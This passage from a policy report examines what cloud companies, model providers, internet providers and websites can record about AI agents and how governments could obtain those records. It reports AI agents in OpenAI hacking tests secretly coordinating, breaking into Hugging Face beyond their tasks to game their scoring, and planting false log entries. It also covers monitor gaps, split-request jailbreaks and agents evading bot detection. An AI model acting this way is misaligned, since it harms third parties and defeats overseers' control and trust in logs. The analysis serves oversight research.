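A national rule also has limited reach over foreign providers. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. The United States has some leverage over large AI data centres because it can threaten to withhold advanced AI chips. That threat has little effect on companies that rent out ordinary servers, which don't need those chips.

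### When the provider can't look inside

Some cloud companies offer confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts the memory of a customer's machine with a key that the company's staff don't have. The data is readable only inside the protected part of the chip. Banks and hospitals use this to protect sensitive information from the cloud company. The company also can't read an agent's instructions from the machine's memory, even if a court orders it to.

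When a customer uses confidential computing, the cloud provider still has records of the account, the bill, the machine's size and hours of use, and the volume of network traffic. Confidential computing therefore does little to weaken a scheme that relies on these records, such as Egan and Heim's, but it would defeat one that required the provider to inspect an agent's work.

It may also help with verification, because the chip can produce a signed statement of which software it started, and an outsider can check the signature. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, customers could use such methods to prove facts about their work without revealing the data. An agent company might use them to prove that its machines run an approved version of its software with logging switched on. But this would require the customer's cooperation, which a fraudster would be unlikely to give,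 and the statement wouldn't cover what the software did after it started.

### The cost and privacy of wider checks

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They argue that their own scheme would affect only a few customers of a few wealthy providers, and that these providers could easily afford it.

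That reply works for training runs but not for checks on everyone who rents a server. A £5 check would be trivial on a contract worth millions but would equal a month's income from the fraudster's server. Small hosting companies would suffer most, and some of their customers might move to larger rivals. A cheaper version could rely on details the company already collects for payment and reserve document checks for suspicious accounts, but it would be easier to deceive.

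Egan and Heim similarly argue that their scheme protects privacy, because a provider can calculate chip-hours from its bills without reading anybody's code or data. But if the checks covered every account, each provider would hold identity records on many people who had done nothing suspicious. Some, such as journalists or political exiles, have good reasons to rent a server anonymously, since the provider might leak their names.

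Enforcing the rules adds to the cost. US regulators hardly enforced the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, but so did evasion. A government that wanted reliable records from thousands of hosting companies would need its own inspectors, and even then it might mainly catch people who were careless.

A government could instead leave identity records with the cloud companies and request them one account at a time, through whatever legal process its courts require. This would protect most customers' privacy and would often be enough to investigate an incident. It would not help the government count agents, and it would work only if the company had checked the customer's name at sign-up and hadn't yet deleted the logs.

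## Model providers: logs of prompts and actions

A model provider can often tell an investigator what an agent did, because the agent's software has to describe the task to the model before every step. A cloud company can usually tell the investigator only who rented the machine the agent ran on. If the model provider's record still exists, it is probably the fullest account of the agent's work that any company holds.

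### What the log contains

For each step, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that the agent's software carries out, such as a flight search. The provider can therefore log the operator's instruction, every tool call and every result, along with the account and the time. The provider may also have the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting.

Models don't normally retain anything between requests, so the software usually resends the session history each time. In the Lisbon booking, which took about forty calls to the model, the last request could contain the instruction, the £180 limit and the results of all the earlier steps. An investigator who found only that request could reconstruct most of the session. The overlap could also help a provider count agent instances, since requests that share a long history probably come from the same instance.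 Helpers that begin with a blank history would be harder to match to the agent that started them.

### What the provider doesn't see

The log records the tool calls the model produced, which may differ from what happened. The agent's software might block a tool call, fail to carry it out or return a false result. It may also act without using the model. For example, ordinary code in the agent might pay for a plane ticket once the user approves. The provider would then have no record of the payment, and an investigator would have to get one from the airline or the card company.

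The account often belongs to the agent's maker, so the provider may not know who the operator is. In the Lisbon case, the provider might find a passenger's name in the prompt, but not the name of the firm in Leeds. Some agents also use models from several providers, so each provider has only part of the session. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. The records of that work are spread across companies that don't share them.

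No provider has a log when an operator runs an open-weight model on their own machine. But many people pay a company to run such a model for them, and that company could log their requests just as OpenAI or Anthropic does.

### How long the records last

When other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through an interface called the API, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated safety checks. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. An API feature for agents also stores working data until the customer deletes it, and may do so even if the customer has a no-retention contract.

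Approved business customers can get zero data retention contracts. Under these contracts, OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It still has account and usage data, so it could tell an investigator how heavily a customer used its models, but not what the customer used them for.

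Automated checks still examine each request under these contracts, but only in isolation, which is a problem when an agent works for hours. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation might be innocent, but together they could point to a planned attack.

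Anthropic responded to this problem by requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for businesses with no-retention contracts. It expected the rule to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". The rule applies wherever a customer uses these models, including through another company's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic has since made some organisations eligible to use Fable with zero retention.

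OpenAI kept its no-retention contracts and developed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the prompts and responses on its own infrastructure, and automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. This protects the customer's secrets, but OpenAI could tell a government little more than that an alert had occurred. The customer, who might be the suspect, would hold the evidence.

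OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must give written notice first, which could prompt a criminal to go elsewhere.

The table shows what a provider could probably give an investigator under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | One week after the agent's work | Two months after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Prompts, responses, account and usage data | Account and usage data, plus anything OpenAI set aside or the customer left stored |
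| OpenAI API, zero retention | Account and usage data | The same |
| OpenAI API, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Account and usage data, type and severity of any alerts | The same |
| Anthropic's most capable models, 30-day retention | Prompts, responses and account data | Account data, plus anything Anthropic set aside |

### Checking a little of everything

A large provider handles far more text than its staff could read, so AI models do most of the checking. Anthropic's classifiers, which check for policy breaches while a model is answering, once added 23% to the cost of running the model. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the added cost to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a costly one only on the small share the light check flags.

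Suppose, for illustration, that the light check adds 0.5% to the cost of every request, and the costly one adds 23% to the 2% of requests that get flagged. The average extra cost is 0.5 + 0.02 × 23, or just under 1%, compared with 23% if the costly check ran on every request. But the costly check can't catch anything that the light check misses, so a company that reports only how well its best monitor performs may overstate how well the whole system works.

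Companies have published few figures on how much they monitor, and most are about agents that their own staff use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that, according to OpenAI, less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. That figure evidently did not cover every kind of work, because the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

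In March 2026 a staff member at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents and found gaps there too. Some traffic was not monitored, including requests from helper agents that other agents had started, and simple tricks could fool the monitors. One of the flaws would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems, so an outside regulator who read only the company's description would probably have missed it.

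What happens after a monitor raises an alert also matters. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research group GovAI, explains that companies test their monitors with made-up records of harmful behaviour. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these records, but not how often the flags reach a person. If monitors flagged 80% of attacks and later filters discarded a quarter of those flags, reviewers would see only 60% of the attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything its employees flag independently, but this offers little reassurance if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of test attacks that reach human review, and the delay before detection.

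Monitors work much better when they can read the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which access to the reasoning raised the average detection rate from 52% to 80%. This advantage may shrink as models get better at completing tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly found that Astra, a newer OpenAI model, is substantially better at this than GPT-5.6. A complete log of such a model's work could show its actions but contain very little about why it took them.

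### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the tests and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

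OpenAI's monitoring had picked up signs of trouble earlier. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test that were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised system offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

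The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet know that its agents were involved, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a third alert led OpenAI's staff to files that the agents had stored with another company, and on 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The link became clear only when the two companies compared records, a week after the attack ended.

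Hugging Face's logs could show which accounts the intruders used and what they took, but could hardly have shown that there were about 700 agents or why they attacked. METR worked out both from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. These agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many didn't know that their tasks were impossible, and were looking for other ways to get a passing score.

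Even with the logs, METR and OpenAI describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would do little to prevent a repeat.

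OpenAI and METR also differ on whether the logs were reliable. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs used by its monitors and graders. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. All were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs, but a government that had read only its report would not have known about the false entries METR found.

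METR's access was limited. Its team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could ask for data, but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, then a larger set of 1,196 after METR pointed out gaps. Many of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board during the main week. The agreed scope left out the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, whether they had used the board to attack anyone else, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response.

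Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of them, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. A government that demanded all of a provider's logs might also end up depending on the provider's own models to read them.

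If the agents had belonged to a customer on standard 30-day terms, the provider could have deleted much of this evidence. The logs of 13 July could have been deleted by 12 August, three days before METR's last visit. The provider could also have deleted the logs from May, when agents first left messages for one another, before the first alert in June. A provider can keep records for longer if it suspects harm before it deletes them.

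### How governments get to see the records

Governments mostly learn what is in these logs when a company decides to tell them. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. It may or may not have been legally required to report the incident. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty direct excerpts. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, requested the agents' records in a public post.

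Providers also publish reports on customers who misuse their models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to automate 80–90% of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*. Claude Code was in public use, and Anthropic itself detected and blocked the campaign. Such reports can give a government leads, but they cover only what the company noticed and chose to publish. A government normally needs a warrant, subpoena or similar legal demand to get a particular customer's records.

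Under testing agreements with governments, testers usually examine a model through an API before its release and don't see the company's live systems. They can learn that a model is good at hacking, but not how many customers have built agents with it or what those agents do.

Some US states have begun to require more. California requires developers of the most advanced models to send its emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with its safety rules. A summary or an audit could reveal weak monitoring, but neither would give officials a copy of the logs.

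The federal government is relying on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Companies have agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

How much these auditors can find depends on the access they get. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and take serious problems to a government body if the company doesn't act on them. That would let officials learn about gaps in monitoring without holding the logs themselves. But the proposal concentrates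 on companies' internal use of AI, so auditors could follow it fully without examining any customers' agents.

### Evidence about customers' agents

The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence of how often customers' agents cause harm. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the safeguards that customers' agents normally have.

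As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, two from companies that shared them anonymously and 24 from public documents. METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use. But 21 of the 24 come from reports that Anthropic published about its models and the other three from an OpenAI blog post, so the list can't show which company's agents misbehave most. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious cases. The list also leaves out crimes like the spying campaign, in which the agent did what its user wanted.

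OpenAI's later experiments suggest that customers' agents may behave quite differently from those in the July tests. When OpenAI repeated the hacking tests with the software and instructions from its public products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the attack. But a company that builds its own agent through the API writes its own instructions and may not use the reviewer, so a government can't judge the safety of those agents from OpenAI's results. If the company has a no-retention contract, OpenAI won't have the logs to check how its agents behaved.

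## Internet service providers: what encrypted traffic reveals

An agent that works online has to use somebody's network, even if no model provider logs what it does. When the agent's software runs on a customer's own computer, the customer's internet service provider carries its traffic and can keep flow records of it.

### What the provider can record

Suppose the office manager in Leeds runs the agent's software on her office computer, which calls a model over the internet. Her internet provider's flow records show the IP addresses, times and volume of each connection, and the port numbers suggest the type of service. The provider knows the firm's name from the contract, but it usually can't tell which computer or employee made a connection, because the office shares one IP address.

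The provider often learns the site's name too. Before connecting, the computer looks up the site's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, often through a server the provider runs. The computer then repeats the name, usually unencrypted, in its opening message to the site. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that other details of that message can show which software library sent it. A provider may therefore be able to tell a web browser from a script.

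An internet service provider could tell from the site name that a program was calling OpenAI's model, because OpenAI's API has a different name from the ChatGPT website. But the program might be a translation tool or a customer-service chatbot rather than an agent.

Traffic volume can be another clue that a customer is running an agent, because an agent can send much more data than it receives, while ordinary web browsing mostly downloads. The median request in Quilici and colleagues' tests is 88,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes of text, and the reply is much shorter. However, photo backups also send more than they receive, and an agent sends much less if its history is stored with the model provider.

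Large networks carry too many packets to examine them all, so their routers often build flow records from a sample, such as one packet in 1,000. A 400-kilobyte request takes about 290 packets, so it has roughly a one-in-four chance of appearing in the records. Sampled records are adequate for estimating monthly traffic to a model provider, but poor for reconstructing what a particular agent did during an afternoon.

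### What encryption and shared addresses hide

Encryption can now hide the site's name as well as the content. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a standard published in March 2026, describes an opening message with two layers. The outer layer names only the company that hosts the site, and the inner layer, which that company can decrypt, names the site itself. An observer learns which host the customer is using but not which of the host's sites.

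This works only if the customer also uses encrypted DNS and the site shares its server address with other sites. Rescorla and colleagues point out that an unencrypted DNS lookup would still reveal the site's name, as would an address that no other site uses.

Internet service providers can still see most sites' names because most sites don't support encrypted opening messages. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned over 13 million domains and found 1.1 million that did, 99.99% of which Cloudflare controlled. About one in five Firefox browsers started a connection with an encrypted opening message on a given day.

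Shared hosting also makes the destination address less useful, and many of the tools that agents use sit behind the same host. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 online servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Cloudflare's network hosted 85.5% of the servers that the researchers could reach. A flow record of a connection to Cloudflare could therefore come from an agent using a tool or a person visiting an unrelated website.

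A virtual private network (VPN) hides even more, because it sends all of a customer's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the VPN company. The internet provider records one long connection to that company and nothing about the sites beyond it. Analysts can often tell when a customer is using a VPN, and *NetAgent* (2026) lists this among the standard tasks of traffic analysis. But many firms require all their staff to use one, so analysts can infer very little about agents from VPN use.

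Once site names and addresses are hidden, an observer has to guess what the traffic is from packet sizes and timing. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) describes this way of selecting traffic as noisy and computationally demanding, even for a state intelligence agency.

### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Encryption hides the words in a message but adds only a small, fixed amount to its length. Many AI services send their answers one token at a time, so packet sizes can reveal word lengths. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*.

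*Whisper Leak*, by two Microsoft researchers (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted replies on their own cloud machines, trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing, and tested them on wordings left out of the training. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines finding the right conversations with avoiding false alarms.

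McDonald and Bar Or then projected what would happen if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For the same 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 20% of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms. Their data can't establish this, because even a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate as high as about one in 3,900. At that rate, among a million conversations, it would find 20 of the 100 about money laundering and wrongly flag about 256 others, so 93% of its alarms would be wrong. The researchers advise reading the projection conservatively.

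McDonald and Bar Or began telling model providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other companies declined to act or didn't reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or thought was probably enough to remove the practical risk from known methods. In their simulations, sending tokens in groups of five also removed most of the risk for most models.

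*NetEcho* (2025) describes a system that got around such defences and recovered about 70% of the information in conversations with medical and legal applications built on models such as GPT-4o. Whether traffic analysis works therefore depends partly on how each model provider sends its text, which the provider can change without telling anybody.

### Recognising agents and their tasks

Agents may be easier to recognise than chatbots, because they fetch files, pause while a tool runs and call the model again. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents. Their classifier distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866 (a score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms). The F1 score stayed above 0.80 when the test included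 agents missing from the classifier's training data.

The researchers had designed their prompts to make each agent use its special functions. Real users are less likely to use those functions every time. Somebody might ask an email-writing agent a casual question about health, and the resulting traffic would look much like any chatbot's.

Zhang and colleagues also guessed people's occupations from the mix of agents they used. With three guesses among 12 broad groups, they were right for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to AI, and for 69.1% of 49 real people, based on the agents those people preferred. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A government that collected this data to count agents would therefore also collect clues about people's jobs, and perhaps their health.

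*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracies from a larger test under even more controlled conditions. The researchers ran ten open-weight models on their own server and recorded 60,000 exchanges. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of prompt with 76.7%. They also recorded teams of two to five agents doing ten kinds of work, such as coding, bargaining and contract analysis, and identified the kind of work with up to 90.7% accuracy.

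In these tests, the right answer was always among the classifier's options, and the researchers assumed that an observer would know where each exchange began and ended. Neither is true on a household connection that is also streaming a film. Small changes also reduced accuracy sharply. When the researchers trained the classifier on teams whose agents talked to each other directly and tested it on teams with a central planner, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Rewording the prompts cut accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%.

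Flow records would be poorly suited to these methods, because they hold totals and the classifiers rely on the order and spacing of packets. In Pouryousef and colleagues' tests, classifiers identified the model 94% of the time from the pattern of bursts alone, compared with 48% from average rates and 30% from volume and direction. A provider would therefore have to record packet-level detail of its customers' traffic, which would cost far more than keeping flow records and intrude much further on customers' privacy.

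Telling harmful agents from harmless ones is harder still. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 runs of agents doing 20 tasks, three of which involved hacking or other misuse. It tested 13 existing traffic classifiers on 209 of the runs, 20 of them malicious. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but a classifier that labelled every run harmless would have been 90.4% accurate, the same as the weakest one tested. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

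The results depended heavily on the type of attack. Four of the classifiers detected nearly every agent that was breaking into a website, because scanning and attacking a site produces distinctive traffic. The same four detected none of the agents that were writing malicious code or trying to escape from a restricted environment. An agent writing a virus produces encrypted traffic much like that of an agent writing a spreadsheet tool.

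When site names are visible, they reveal more than packet patterns. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that run on a user's own machine and research questions online. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 domains in quick succession for each question. From the names and timing of these visits, the researchers' system recovered over 73% of the content of the prompts, according to a similarity measure they designed. The attack still worked when they hid 40% of the visits. But they assumed that the user had no VPN, encrypted DNS or encrypted site names, and they note that agents running on a company's servers don't expose their browsing in this way.

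None of these studies tested how well a detector would find agents among all of a town's traffic. Li and colleagues recorded only agent traffic, and the unfamiliar traffic in Zhang and colleagues' harder test came from other agents. A national detector would also have to distinguish agents from games, video calls, security cameras and software updates.

### Why most alarms could be wrong

Suppose, hypothetically, that a detector flags 99% of connections that come from agents and wrongly flags 1% of all others. This would be an excellent result in most of the experiments above. How many of its alarms are right depends on how common agents are:

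share of alarms that are wrong = 0.01 × (1 − p) / [0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.99 × p]

Here p is the share of connections that come from agents. The table applies the formula to a million connections.

| Connections from agents | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |

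If agents make 0.1% of connections, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 9,000 for 90% of the alarms to be correct. Nobody has shown a rate that low on real household traffic.

Malicious agents are presumably much rarer than agents in general, so the problem is worse when trying to detect them. One of the better classifiers in Li and colleagues' test caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones. If only one agent run in 1,000 were malicious, about 93% of that classifier's alarms would be false.

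A government that only wants a total can tolerate false alarms if it knows how often they occur. If agents accounted for 0.1% of connections, the hypothetical detector would flag about 1.1% of all connections. A statistician who knew both error rates could calculate the true 0.1% from that figure. But if the false-alarm rate were really 1.1% and the statistician believed it was 1%, the estimate would be 0.2%, twice the true figure. A new games console or a popular backup program could easily change the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points.

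Watching the same household for longer helps if random noise causes the false alarms, because several alarms in a week are then strong evidence of an agent. It doesn't help if the household's security camera causes them, because the camera will do so every day.

Even a perfect detector of connections wouldn't show how many agents are running, because one agent can open a hundred connections and several agents on one computer can share a single connection to a model provider.

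### What different networks carry

Household providers can't see most of what agents do when they run in the cloud, as in the original Lisbon booking, because traffic between data centres never crosses their networks. The home provider of the fraudster with the £5 server would see very little of his activity, perhaps only one encrypted connection to the server when he set it up.

An internet service provider can miss some of an agent's work even when the agent's software runs on a home computer. Li and colleagues observed that Claude Code passes its web searches to the model's servers, so the local network carries mainly traffic to and from the model. When the agent opens a particular page, however, the home computer fetches it and the local provider carries that connection. An agent with a local model makes no calls to a model provider, and its traffic may look like that of any script that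 visits websites.

The table compares four places from which a government might get records.

| Source of records | Can it identify the customer? | Agent on the customer's own machine | Agent in a cloud data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household provider | Yes, but not the person or device | Connections to the model and websites | Only the exchange between the customer and the agent service |
| Mobile network | Usually, down to one SIM card | The same, while the device is off Wi-Fi | The same, while the device is off Wi-Fi |
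| Exchange point | No, only internet addresses | Whatever part of the traffic crosses the exchange, often sampled | Some traffic between data centres |
| DNS server | Only if its operator has the customer's details | Names looked up and times, but no volumes | Lookups by cloud machines that use that server |

A mobile network can often link traffic to one person's phone, which a home internet provider can't do. But phones move between mobile networks and Wi-Fi, so each network has only part of the record. There is also less evidence on how well traffic analysis works on mobile networks. *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?* (2025) notes that most studies of recognising websites from encrypted traffic used Wi-Fi or VPN connections, although some researchers have done it on 4G.

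An exchange point is where many networks connect to pass traffic to one another. It's the only one of the four that might carry much traffic between data centres, but large cloud companies also have private links to one another and to the biggest internet providers. Two machines in the same cloud can exchange data without using any outside network. A government's count of agent traffic at an exchange might therefore fall just because two companies had set up a private link.

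A DNS server's records show which names customers looked up, so they are an easy way to see whether interest in a model provider's API is growing. They don't show how much customers used the API, partly because computers store an address for minutes or hours. An agent that calls a model forty times may look up the API's name only once. When customers switch to another company's encrypted DNS, the records go to that company, which may be abroad, instead of to their internet provider.

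Employers and websites can gather better evidence than any of these networks. An employer can log which program on a work computer looked up a model provider's name and whether it then started running commands. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests this combination as a sign of an agent. Websites can examine how a visitor types and scrolls, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes. A network provider can do neither, and national laws on interception and data retention limit what it may keep of the data it can see.

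### What nobody knows about attacking agents

Governments would most like to recognise agents that are carrying out attacks. In a policy paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that knowledge of such agents' signatures, behaviour and strategies is "almost entirely lacking". A signature is a trace that defenders can recognise from earlier attacks, such as a piece of code, an address or a pattern of traffic.

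Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six questions that detection has to answer:

- Is the activity agentic or directed by a human?
- Is the agent staying within its authorised limits?
- Is its behaviour malicious?
- What methods, models and other components does the attack use?
- Is it an isolated incident or part of a campaign?
- Who is responsible, and on whose authority is the agent acting?

Network records are probably most useful for identifying campaigns, because a provider or internet exchange may notice the same few addresses contacting hundreds of organisations. The records can't show what limits an agent's operator set. They also may not show whether an agent or a person is behind the traffic, since skilled human attackers use automated tools too.

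According to the paper, signatures of attacking agents will probably be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks, and will go out of date sooner. Google has documented malicious software called PROMPTFLUX, which uses Google's Gemini model and includes an instruction to rewrite the software's whole code every hour. A defender who looked for last week's code would miss it. Its regular calls to Gemini might be easier to spot, at least until the attackers varied the timing. Attacking agents' traffic may also look routine, because they can use the same administrative tools as the agents run by a company's own IT department.

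Attackers can also spread the work across companies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which splitting a request for malicious code between two models succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either model alone. Each model provider would record a fairly innocent request, and a network provider would record encrypted connections to two popular services.

The paper recommends public funding for agent honeypots, decoy systems that attract attacking agents and record what they do. These could supply traffic that researchers know comes from real attacks, which the laboratory studies lack. But honeypots can't show how common such attacks are elsewhere, and an agent that recognised a decoy could leave or behave differently. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose an international exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others would combine their warnings, because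 they expect no single company to see enough of an attack to recognise it.

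## Websites, agent identifiers and government registers

A website receives an agent's requests in readable form, so its owner can record which pages the agent opened, what it entered in a form and how quickly it typed, none of which an internet service provider can record. Many site owners leave this recording to a content delivery network, a company whose servers sit between visitors and the site, store copies of its pages and block unwanted traffic. Cloudflare, one of these companies, handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, according to Lee and Becker in *Your site, your rules*. It can compare visitors across a large part of the web, while a site owner can record only visits to their own site.

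### How a site tells agents from people

The simplest way for a website to recognise an AI agent is to read the user-agent string, a line of text that normally comes with each request and names the visitor's software. Cooperative agents give their own names there. Anyone can copy a name, so some agent makers also publish the internet addresses their agents use. If a request carries an agent's name but comes from an unlisted address, the site can treat it as a fake.

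*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only seven of its 30 agents had both stable names and published IP address ranges. For 21, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six agents explicitly used the same kind of name as the Chrome browser and connected from home or local IP addresses. The maker of Browser Use advertised that the agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". The researchers relied on public documents and companies' comments and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their makers have documented.

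Names and addresses are of little use when an agent drives an ordinary browser on its user's own computer. The browser sends its usual name, and the request comes from the user's home IP address. The site then has to rely on the browser's traits or the visitor's behaviour. Scripts on the page can read traits such as screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, which together form a browser fingerprint.

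In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested both kinds of evidence. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum, and ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each. They also collected 546 recordings of 56 students doing the same tasks. They then trained classifiers on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest.

The classifier's F1 score was 0.82 using browser traits alone and above 0.999 using behaviour alone. It made no mistakes when it used both. Browser traits did worse because they mostly describe the computer, and three of the agents had identical fingerprints on the same Mac.

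The agents' behaviour differed much more. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac. Skyvern, an open-source agent, entered all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then typed the rest one at a time, about 10 milliseconds apart. People typed more slowly and far less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

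Wang and colleagues then compared their classifier with the bot detection that Cloudflare sells. Theirs detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's detected one.

The perfect score came from a test set with only about 109 recordings of people, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.7%. At that rate, most alarms would be wrong on a site where only 1% of visitors were agents. The students also used their own computers, and the researchers warn that agents and people may share browser fingerprints more often in practice.

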